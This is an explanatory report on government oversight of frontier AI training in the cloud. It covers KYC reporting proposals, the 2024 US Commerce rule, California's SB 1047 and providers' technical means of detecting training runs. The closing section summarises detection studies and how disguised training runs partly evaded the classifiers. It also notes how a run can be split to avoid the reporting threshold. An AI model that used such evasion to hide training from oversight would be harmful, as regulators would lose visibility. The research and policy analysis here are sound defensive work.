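# AI Training in the Cloud: Government Reporting, Scrutiny and the Grounds for Intervention

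## Rented computers, frontier models and the question for governments

Cloud training means developing an artificial intelligence (AI) model on computers rented from another company and used over a network. Several developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable models of their time, work this way, largely because the computers are so expensive to buy. A cloud provider, the company that rents out the computers, knows whom it bills and how much computing each customer uses. Governments have asked whether providers should report this information when a customer trains a very large model, and whether the size of a training job could ever entitle a state to restrict or stop it. Most of the law on the subject is American because the main cloud and chip companies are American. The main comparison is with the European Union.

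### What a training run is

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts them. In the usual first stage for a language model, the computers use the model to predict the next word in a passage of text, measure how far off the prediction was, and shift the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved it. They then repeat the process with the next batch of text. Later stages replace the passages with tasks and score the model's attempts, but the computers still adjust the parameters in small steps. A whole run lasts days to months.

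The measure of all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. The total for a run is a product of four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of running × top speed of one chip (FLOP per second) × share of that speed the chips actually reach

As an illustration in round numbers, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations if they run for 100 days at 40 per cent of top speed. A compute threshold in a law is a number of operations above which a duty applies. Cloud providers already have most of the information needed to calculate a customer's total, because they bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that chip-hours can be converted into total operations.

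One example is GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that it was trained on 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The article gives no source for the duration and calculates the cost from it, assuming $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, so both figures are estimates. Even on the shorter estimate, a single GPU would need nearly 25,000 years to do the same work, which is why so many chips are needed.

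Chips can divide the work of training only if they stay synchronised. Each chip holds part of the model or processes part of the data, and the chips constantly exchange results so that they all start the next step from the same parameters. A slow cable or chip makes the rest wait. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had both problems. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company faced delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to its other sites. The mix of GPU types inside Colossus 1 also made it a poor place to train, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

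SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to a competitor, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which wanted it mainly for inference (running a finished model for paying customers). Inference can be split into many small jobs and run across several modest data centres, whereas training needs thousands of GPUs on fast links, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* explains. The number of chips a customer rents is therefore weak evidence of what the customer does with them. CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal* reports that Colossus 1, though rented mainly for inference, has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, over twice the number that Infobae reports for Astra's training.

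### How renting works

In the basic arrangement, which US rules call infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider owns, houses, powers and repairs the chips. The customer logs in remotely, installs its own software and data, and pays by the hour or reserves a block of machines for years. The customer also decides what the machines compute, which distinguishes IaaS from the use of a ready-made AI product such as a chatbot. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) excludes such products from its definition of a compute provider.

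According to Heim and colleagues, developers rent computing power because a data centre for frontier training requires a huge upfront payment and because large operators run such centres more cheaply. A developer short of computing power this quarter also cannot wait years for a new site, which needs land, a grid connection, substations and cooling before the first chip can start.

Rental also leaves the provider in control of the machines. Egan and Heim write that a seller cannot take back a chip once it has left the country, whereas a provider can see how much computing a renter uses and cut the renter off at any stage. Commercial contracts partly reflect this control. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic pays rent of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, which is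 also the shorter estimate for the length of Astra's training. A provider can therefore end a customer's work on its machines for ordinary business reasons, with no government involved.

### Who rents and who owns

Anthropic is the clearest case of a frontier developer that rents its computing. According to its prospectus, its main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with SpaceX as a further source, and it has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing and infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic calls Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner" and says it uses over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic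 spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

SpaceX trains its models on machines it owns. The prospectus passage that Willison reproduced lists Colossus II, the company's newer site, as the training location for Grok 5. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips and rents other chips to outside customers. Heim and colleagues give Meta as an example of a company that supplies computing power mostly to itself.

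OpenAI both leases and owns data centers. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports one of its leases, and Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* quotes a November 2026 company statement about "the campuses we own and operate". The balance can shift within months. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* describes reports that OpenAI was returning to plans to lease entire facilities instead of building them.

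Suppose a law required cloud providers to report every customer that trains a frontier model, and required nothing of anyone else. SpaceX's agreements give Anthropic capacity at Colossus II, where SpaceX also trains Grok 5. If Anthropic trained a new Claude model there, SpaceX would have to report it. SpaceX's own training run at the same site, perhaps just as large, would go unreported because SpaceX is not a cloud customer. Yet the danger a frontier model poses does not depend on who owns the chips. A reporting duty that applied only to rented computers would miss some of the largest developers and give the others a reason to buy their own.

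Ownership is also hard to determine, since a developer can rent the chips, the building and the electricity under separate contracts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. In a newer programme, Anthropic Direct, outside partners find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity from them. Forlini describes this as Anthropic "essentially standing up its own data centers", although contractually the company is still a tenant. A legislator would have to decide whether those partners are cloud providers, and a small change in the contracts might change the answer even if the training stayed the same.

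Egan and Heim saw the gap early and suggested that a reporting scheme might also cover large companies that use their own machines. Heim and colleagues said that a developer should not be able to evade the rules by classing its computing as internal. Under either proposal, however, when the provider and the developer are the same company, the developer is reporting on itself, and regulators lose the independent source of information that made cloud providers attractive to them.

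Even a separate provider may not be neutral. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google supply Anthropic, invest in it and compete with it in AI. A duty on providers would therefore have them watch a competitor on the state's behalf.

### Five degrees of state involvement

States already make private companies watch their customers. Heim and colleagues cite airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some travellers, and banks, which must know whose money they move. The banking practice gave its name to the know-your-customer (KYC) duty, a legal duty to establish who a customer is before or while serving it. For a cloud provider, KYC would mean finding out which company, and which owner behind it, stands behind an account. The state can then go further by degrees:

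1. Keeping records: a provider stores each customer's identity and chip-hours, and hands them over only if an official asks.
2. Reporting: a provider tells the US Commerce Department, unprompted, that a foreign customer has trained a highly capable model, as a 2024 US proposal envisaged.
3. Inspection: officials pick training runs at random and check whether the developer described them truthfully.
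4. Licensing: an exporter needs the Commerce Department's permission before it ships certain advanced chips to Malaysia, a current requirement that National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes.
5. Stopping: a government orders a provider to cut off a customer in the middle of a training run.

Records, reports and inspections give the state information. Licensing and stopping training runs limit what a company may do, and only these two count as intervention here. The distinction is less firm in practice. If a developer must report a run in advance and wait for a reply before starting, the report works as a licence, even if it is legally classed as a reporting requirement.

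The higher degrees also depend on the lower ones. An official who wants to stop a run has to know that it exists, whose it is and which provider hosts it. Supporters of reporting see this as an advantage, while opponents can reasonably fear that a register built to collect information will make later restrictions easy.

### Three answers

What follows, for the state, from the bare fact that a company is training a frontier model on rented machines?

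One answer is that training a frontier model in the cloud is enough by itself to warrant oversight. Heim and colleagues hold a version of this view, arguing that providers should be legally required to secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, enforce the rules by withholding computing power. Egan and Heim want providers to report high-risk customers and the government to be able to make providers deny access to "entities of concern". They argue that more computation typically produces a more capable model, and that nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, will come with the added capability. The state should therefore examine the largest runs before anyone has demonstrated harm.

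Neither paper proposes that a government halt a run merely because it is large. Heim and colleagues reserve enforcement for customers who break rules, which leaves open what the rules should require. The weakest step in the argument is the one from size to danger. FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, and developers keep learning to train more capable models with the same amount. Egan and Heim say that any threshold would need regular revision for this reason.

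Another answer is to accept reporting but reject intervention. On this view, governments should know about large runs because they cannot prepare for new models if they first learn of them from press releases, but a run's size is no evidence of wrongdoing and gives no ground for restricting it. The US government's position in 2024 came closest to this view, though its scheme did not cover American customers. As Heim and colleagues describe it, providers were to identify their foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues themselves proposed adding verification and enforcement. Defenders of reporting without intervention also have to explain what officials would do with an alarming report if they had no power to act on it. They can reply that other laws, such as those on weapons or export control, may give officials that power once the facts are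 known.

The last answer is that the state should demand neither reports nor restraint unless it has evidence of danger or a foreign security concern. On this view, training a model is otherwise lawful business, and renting the equipment for it is no more suspicious than renting a factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, has acted consistently with this view. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises its November 2026 rule, which concerns remote use of advanced chips by companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries. An American developer that rents the same chips to train a model falls outside that concern. That BIS holds this view is an inference from the scope of one rule, and an export office has no mandate to regulate domestic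 training anyway.

The chipmaker Nvidia has voiced a similar distrust of broad controls. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes an Nvidia vice president dismissing that January's chip export rules as "government overreach" that would do nothing for American security. Nvidia had a commercial interest in selling chips, and the remark was about export controls, so it indicates at most how the company might lean on cloud reporting.

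Where there is a foreign concern, this last answer allows stronger measures than the second, so it is not simply the mildest of the three. BIS requires a licence in such cases, and a report is not enough. For domestic developers, the difficulty is timing. If dangerous abilities become visible only when a model is largely trained, a state that waits for evidence will act on finished models and rarely on training runs.

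## The 2024 US proposal to make cloud providers report

The American plan to make cloud providers report AI training grew out of a measure against hackers. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department published a proposed rule, a draft on which the public may comment before the department adopts a binding version. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency…* (2024) would require American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and notify the department when one of those customers trains a large enough AI model. Providers would not have to report American customers who train the same model.

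### Two executive orders and an emergency

Someone who wants to attack an American company can rent a server from an American cloud provider and attack from it. By the time investigators obtain the provider's records, the attacker may have moved to another rented machine. Some attackers also rent through foreign resellers, companies that rent out a provider's computing power and may never have asked who their customers are.

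President Trump signed executive order 13984 against this practice on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. The order, a president's instruction to federal agencies, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. The rules would also let the department bar foreign customers from American clouds, individually or by country, where there was a record of cyberattacks. The department invited early comments in September 2021 and received 21, but it had not published draft rules when President Biden signed executive order 14110 on 30 October 2023.

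Order 14110 was a long order on AI safety, and its cloud provisions were a small part of it. They directed the department to require a report whenever a foreign person used an American provider to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have to verify their own customers and report the same kind of training to the American provider, which would pass the reports on. The provider would have to stop supplying any reseller that refused to report. (The order also placed reporting duties on AI developers themselves, under a different statute.)

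The cloud rules rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president regulate dealings that involve foreign interests after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. President Obama declared the relevant emergency, over malicious cyber activity, on 1 April 2015, and it lapses unless the president renews it every year. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) is one such renewal. This legal basis largely explains why the proposal covers only foreign customers. The department could hardly have used a statute on foreign threats to demand reports on an American company training a model for itself.

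### Who counts as a provider or a foreign customer

The proposal defines a provider as any "United States person" that offers infrastructure as a service. That phrase covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law (with their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. American resellers also count as providers. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies do not, because several commenters had argued that including them would go beyond order 13984. A subsidiary that resells its parent's machines would presumably count as a foreign reseller, so the parent would still have to obtain reports from it.

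The Bureau of Industry and Security defined cloud services broadly, to include free trials, part of a shared machine, whole machines, and services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. A student in Lisbon who takes a free trial would go through the same kind of identity check as a company renting a hundred thousand GPUs, because only the reporting duty depends on AI training.

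A foreign customer is one that is not a US person. A company's status depends on where it is incorporated, so a firm registered in Delaware counts as a US person even if everyone who owns or controls it lives abroad. The bureau therefore told providers to look at beneficial owners, the individuals who own at least 25 per cent of a customer or exercise "substantial control" over it. An account falls outside the rule only if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons.

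That test works well for a shell company with one foreign owner, but less well for the Delaware subsidiary of a large foreign company with thousands of shareholders, none of whom owns a quarter of it. Whether anyone there has substantial control depends on what that phrase means, and the bureau asked commenters for help defining it. The duty to report AI training might still apply to the subsidiary's transactions, because it covers those made "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, which includes a foreign parent.

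### From sign-up to report

A hypothetical Norwegian software company, Fjordlys, wants to rent a few servers from an American provider. One founder, a Norwegian, owns 40 per cent of the company, and the other, a Canadian living in Oslo, owns 30 per cent.

Before opening the account, the provider would have to follow its customer identification programme, the written KYC procedure that the proposal requires of every provider. It would collect the company's name, principal place of business, country of registration, means of payment, email address and telephone number, the places from which the company will use the service, and the names of both founders as beneficial owners. It would also record the IP addresses from which Fjordlys logs in, with the date and time. It would then verify the identities of the founders and the company, perhaps against passports and the Norwegian company register.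 The provider could choose its own method, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is. For cases where it can't, the programme would have to specify when the provider refuses the account, allows restricted use under closer monitoring, or closes the account. The provider would have to keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

Providers would not have to verify an American customer's identity in this way, but they would have to find out that the customer is American. i2Coalition (2024), an industry group, objected that this would probably mean collecting data on everyone.

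Fjordlys runs its website on the servers for a year, and the department receives no report naming it. But the provider must certify its identification programme to the department every year. The certification includes a description of the tools the provider uses to detect large training runs and the number of foreign accounts whose holders it has failed to verify.

On 1 March, Fjordlys signs a contract to rent 120,000 GPUs for the 30 days of April to train a language model. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second and reaches 40 per cent of that speed, the run will take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

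This would trigger a report only if the planned model counts as a large one whose "potential capabilities" could be used in cyberattacks. These capabilities include finding software vulnerabilities, generating disinformation, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords or access). Nearly any capable language model can write a deceptive email, so this part of the definition excludes very little. Which models are covered would depend mainly on technical conditions, such as an amount of training computation, that the department was to publish separately and update as the technology changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security put no number in the proposal.

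Order 14110 contained a provisional test, to apply until the department set its own. A model qualified if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. Fjordlys meets both conditions, since its 120,000 chips have a combined top speed of 1.2 × 10²⁰. If it rented 60,000 of the same chips for 60 days, it would perform the same number of operations, but its cluster would fall below the required speed, so it could avoid the report without hiding anything.

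The provider must report once it has "knowledge" of such a transaction. The bureau took its definition of knowledge from export control law, where it includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a company can't avoid the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. In Fjordlys's case, the provider is unlikely to be unaware of the transaction. Egan and Heim point out that orders on this scale usually go through a sales team and that developers have to request scarce GPUs in advance.

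The deadline is 15 calendar days, so the report on the contract of 1 March is due by 16 March, before training starts. Had Fjordlys rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have had 15 days to report to the provider, and the provider would have had until 31 March to file with the department. The report repeats the identifying details from sign-up and adds:

- an estimate of the number of operations in the run
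- the expected start and completion dates
- information on training practices, including the type of AI chip
- the arrangements for protecting the finished model's parameters from theft
- any security breach in the past four years in which outsiders or employees gained unauthorised access to model parameters or source code

The department estimated that a provider would need 20 minutes on average to complete a report, which looks optimistic. A provider could take the payment details and chip type from its own files, but it would have to ask Fjordlys about old break-ins and could do little to check the answer.

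The department can then ask follow-up questions, and the provider has 15 days to answer them. The reporting provision doesn't require Fjordlys to wait for approval, as a licence would, so it can start training on 1 April whether or not an official has read the report.

The Bureau of Industry and Security included examples of some less obvious cases in the proposal. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays part of the investment in credits for its own cloud. The credits count as a reportable transaction if the investor has reason to believe that the developer will use them to train a large model. Cloud companies sometimes invest in the developers they supply, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic, though the rule would not cover Anthropic because it is American. In another example, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, and must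 report once changes made during training turn it into a large one. In a third, the machines are in someone else's building, and the company that trains the model must report, but the building's owner need not.

### Exemptions, bans and penalties

A provider could obtain an exemption from the identification programme by showing the department that it already had good defences against abuse of its service. It would need a written plan for spotting and acting on warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or odd account activity. Cooperation with police investigations would count in its favour. The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded the AI training reports from the exemption, so an exempt provider would still have to recognise and report a foreign customer's large training run.

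The grounds for barring customers are different. The Secretary of Commerce could forbid providers to open or maintain an account for a particular foreign person, or attach conditions, after finding that the person had a pattern of using American clouds for cyberattacks or of reselling them to attackers. The Secretary could do the same to foreign persons anywhere in a country if a significant number of people there did so. The Secretary would consult other departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business before choosing a measure. A ban would last up to 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. The document is inconsistent about when a ban would start. The explanatory part gives 30 days after publication, while the draft rule gives providers at least 180 days before they must act.

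None of this would affect Fjordlys, because a training run of any size is not evidence of a cyberattack and a report on the run is not grounds for a ban. The proposal also gives the department a less conspicuous way to intervene. When it assesses a provider's compliance, it may consider whether foreign customers are likely to train large models on the provider's machines, recommend measures against that risk, and open a review of particular transactions under an existing set of rules. Those rules cover technology supplied by or linked to designated foreign adversaries, such as China and Russia, so a Norwegian company would probably have little to fear from them, but a report on a Chinese company's training run might lead to a review.

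The proposal uses the penalties in IEEPA. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. At $3 per chip-hour, Fjordlys's April contract is worth about $259 million, so a provider that failed to report it could in principle owe $518 million. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

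The department estimated that between 25 and 1,837 providers would be subject to the proposal and its penalties, and that the total cost would be between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The higher provider count includes every telecommunications reseller in the country. For its own staff costs, the department assumed 500 notifications, with two officials each spending ten hours on every one. At its stated hourly rate, that comes to about $1 million, although the document gives $409,200.

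### The case for a frontier KYC scheme

Egan and Heim published their proposal before Executive Order 14110, when no American provider had a duty to verify who was renting its advanced chips. They wanted know-your-customer (KYC) checks to begin at the amount of computation typically used for the most capable models of the day, and suggested the level used for OpenAI's GPT-4. Ordinary cloud customers would not notice the scheme. A customer that reached the threshold would have to disclose its owners, directors and purpose, whatever its nationality, and would lose access if it did not complete the checks.

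The Commerce proposal is broader than that design because it would identify every foreign customer, including the student with the free trial, but narrower because it would not cover American developers, even those at the frontier. Egan and Heim had suggested combining the two approaches, with light checks for all cloud accounts under order 13984 and thorough ones above the threshold. The department proposed the light checks and added reports on large training runs, but only for foreigners.

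One of Egan and Heim's concerns was that companies in China could rent chips that American export controls prevented them from buying, and that nobody was tracking the rentals. They favoured monitoring these rentals over banning them, because a ban might push Chinese customers towards other suppliers and reduce American companies' market share.

Egan and Heim wanted to include American customers because the models pose the same unpredictable dangers wherever the developer is registered. They also thought the government knew too little about frontier AI to regulate it well. If providers identified the companies doing the largest training runs, officials would know whom to talk to about risks and would learn about the technology by running the scheme. Seven leading American AI companies had just accepted voluntary safety commitments that nobody could enforce. If the government made them mandatory,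 a provider could ask for proof of compliance before renting out the chips.

Providers would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Most of the suggested warning signs concern foreign ties or sanctions lists, but two could apply to any company: unclear sources of funding, and a request for far more computation than current leading models need. Under the second, an American laboratory would become high-risk by being the first to train a much larger model. That may be desirable for early warning, but the label would be hard to defend when the company has done nothing wrong.

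Egan and Heim took their model from banking and acknowledged its problems there. American banks were legally required to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but regulators did not enforce the rule and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers then learned to split their deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. A developer might likewise split a project between several cloud providers, and the providers would have to share information to detect this, which competition law may restrict. US financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a much lighter burden for cloud providers because so few customers would reach the reporting threshold.

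They were less sure of the legal basis. They hoped to use Executive Order 13984 and recommended a new order if that proved too narrow, as they thought likely for companies that train on their own machines. But a new order would not have been enough by itself, because a president can impose duties on private companies only with authority from the Constitution or a statute, and IEEPA requires a foreign element. A KYC scheme for American developers would need a different statute, either existing or new.

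### California's duty on computing clusters

State legislatures don't depend on foreign-emergency powers, and California's tried to create a domestic duty in the same year. Senate Bill 1047, introduced by Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, dealt mainly with developers of very large models, but one section covered operators of a "computing cluster". The bill defined a cluster almost exactly as order 14110 had, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

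The duty would have applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. The operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. The same rules would have applied to Fjordlys and an American rival.

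In other respects the bill required less of a provider than the federal proposal did. Operators did not have to report anyone unprompted, so the attorney general would have needed some reason to ask for information. But the bill went further on intervention by requiring operators to be able to promptly shut down any resources that a customer was using to train or run models. The section on clusters did not specify when an operator should do this. Supporters could see the requirement as a precaution, but a customer about to spend $100 million on a run might reasonably have wanted to know who could shut it down and on what grounds.

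Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Senate Bill 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted a year later, places duties on developers but has no KYC requirement for cluster operators.

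### What became of the federal proposal

Trump revoked order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI. Together these steps removed the instruction behind the Commerce proposal's AI provisions, but neither automatically withdrew the proposal. Order 13984 provides for identity checks, records and bans on abusive customers, but not for reporting training runs.

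Trump had signed order 13984 himself, and he left it unchanged in January 2025. That June he amended the order that had declared the cyber emergency but kept the emergency in force. Order 13984 therefore still appears to be in effect, as long as the president renews the emergency each spring.

The rule seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, gives its status as "processing consultation" and dates that status to 29 April 2024, when the comment period closed. Neither entry records a final rule or a withdrawal. "Pending" is the best available description as of December 2026, though a notice issued after those entries were compiled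 could have changed the rule's status.

The department could still finish the identity checks under order 13984. To require the AI reports, it would need a new presidential instruction or a bold reading of order 13984. The draft offers slight support for that reading, because its formal list of legal authorities includes order 13984 and an earlier order on technology supply chains but omits order 14110. But the explanatory text repeatedly describes the AI reports as carrying out order 14110, and a provider challenging the reports in court would surely quote that text.

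Meanwhile the department has turned to export controls. Its November 2026 rule also has a know-your-customer element, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), but it is aimed at users from China and certain other countries. If Fjordlys trained its model for the Norwegian market, neither rule would require its American provider to tell the department.

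## What a cloud provider can know about a customer's training

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would require a report once a provider has "knowledge" of a foreign customer's large training run. Fjordlys's provider could easily know, because the contract stated what the 120,000 GPUs were for. If another customer rented the same GPUs without giving a reason, its provider would have to work out from the outside what the machines were doing. Heim and colleagues explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers look at a customer's code and data only with permission, to keep the machines running, or when legally compelled.

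### Four roles for a provider

The duties that Heim and colleagues would place on cloud providers amount to four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and, in some cases, enforcer.

As a securer, a cloud provider protects the customer's model, data and designs from theft by guarding the building, hardware and network. Large providers already do this well enough to stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers, so the paper recommends stricter standards for sites that can train frontier models. Customers share the work, since a developer that is careless about its employees' access can undo the provider's precautions.

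A cloud provider acting as a record keeper records who used how much computing power and when. In many cases, it would share this information only when an official had legal grounds to ask for it, for instance to trace who had trained a model involved in an accident.

A provider acting as a verifier checks what customers declare. If a developer says that it trained several small models rather than one large one, the provider compares that statement with what the machines did. Occasional checks might be enough for less risky work, while riskier work might need continuous monitoring.

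A cloud provider acting as an enforcer cuts off customers that break the rules. Stopping one particular model is much harder than closing an account, because the provider can't tell which model a customer is running without seeing code or data. An official who wants a provider to shut down a single dangerous model may therefore have to settle for cutting off everything the customer runs. Heim and colleagues separate enforcement from verification. The reason for cutting off a customer may come from the police, and a violation that a provider discovers may lead to a fine rather than a loss of access.

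A reporting duty depends mostly on the provider verifying who the customer is, whether the customer is training a model, and how much computation the training takes.

### Identity checks

Providers already hold names, billing addresses, bank or card details, tax numbers, and the times and IP addresses of logins. Customers can falsify much of this, and AI tools that generate convincing images of identity documents make falsifying it easier. But very few customers can pay for a frontier training run, so a provider can investigate each of them thoroughly. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banks, which may commission an intelligence report on a risky customer and its owners. Egan and Heim would also make providers responsible for noticing when one company poses as several customers. They think providers probably look for this already, to stop people getting around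 the terms of service.

The provider usually knows much less about whom the customer is working for. An American consultancy that trains a model for a foreign client looks like any other American customer, unless the provider asks about the client and gets an honest answer. When a company buys computing through a reseller, the provider may know only the reseller's name, while the name of the company doing the training is in the reseller's files.

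The November 2026 BIS rule is meant to identify the users behind such intermediaries. According to National Law Review, BIS expects exporters of advanced chips to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether companies from China and certain other countries own or control them. If the data centre can't or won't explain its checks, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping. The exporter therefore gets information from a business closer to the real user, but still relies on that business's answers.

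### Telling training from other work

The rental order is a provider's earliest clue that a customer is planning a large training run. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought that a customer asking for tens of thousands of AI chips with fast links between them was much more likely than others to be planning one. That clue has become unreliable, as Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 mainly for inference shows. To learn more, a provider has to measure what the chips are doing.

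Without opening a customer's files, a cloud provider can measure how busy the chips are, how much electricity they draw, how fast data moves in and out of their memory, and how much traffic passes between machines. In six interviews, providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect this information already, to improve their services. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, move data between machines in regular patterns, and exchange little data with the internet.

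Training also differs physically from inference. Inference takes only a forward pass, the calculation from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a passage of text takes about three times as much as running the model on it. The provider can't measure this ratio directly because it doesn't know how much text the customer is processing, but the repeated cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update leaves traces in the power and memory readings.

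Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether those traces are enough. They recorded nine standard Nvidia GPU readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to data-centre chips. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video processing and scientific simulation. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to label 30-second stretches of readings as training or not, and tested it on runs left out of its training data.

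The classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate. It missed 1.1 per cent of the training stretches and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of the others as training. Its accuracy was higher than the 95 per cent reported in a 2022 study of a related task. Heim and colleagues cited that study when they warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

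Suppose a provider hosts 200 very large jobs, ten of which are training runs. If the 3.06 per cent rate applied to whole jobs, the provider would wrongly report about six customers along with the ten real cases. In practice it could do better by examining all 86,400 half-minute stretches of a 30-day job. But the errors probably cluster, because a simulation that resembles training in one stretch is likely to resemble it in others, and more measurements of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake. A sensible provider would ask the customer before filing a report. Heim and colleagues propose a similar process, in which the customer declares what it is doing, the provider checks the declaration against its measurements, and a person follows up on doubtful cases.

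A bigger limitation is that Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight GPUs at once, all in one machine, compared with the 100,000 reported for GPT-6 Astra. Larger scale may make training easier to recognise, because the chips in a training run exchange data in distinctive ways, and the classifier recognised training spread over several GPUs more reliably than training on one. But results from eight GPUs may not carry over to a frontier cluster.

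The readings also have to be genuine. Usually the provider's software runs underneath the customer's and can collect them independently. But some large customers rent "bare metal", machines on which they control all the software, and a provider that took its readings from that software would have to trust the customer. The provider would still control the network and the power supply.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Its macro-averaged F1 score, which counts missed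 cases and false alarms and gives the three categories equal weight, was 0.955 out of 1. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, which appeared as a short, quiet phase in the power signal.

The probe needs physical access to the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp count this as a burden because they have an outside inspector in mind, but a cloud provider already has that access. The burden would matter if a company like SpaceX trained on its own machines, because a regulator would have to send an inspector. It is also unclear how well the method transfers to other GPUs, since the experiment used only one.

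Both teams tested whether a customer could hide a training run by making it look like something else. Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of their training runs. When they left one type of disguise out of the classifier's examples and then tested it on that type, it was right 92.2 per cent of the time on average. The figure fell to between 43 and 87 per cent against disguises designed with knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Gargiulo and Kulp detected their hardest disguise 48 to 88 per cent of the time. An extra rule raised this to at least 98 per cent, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so the improvement is little evidence that they could detect a new one.

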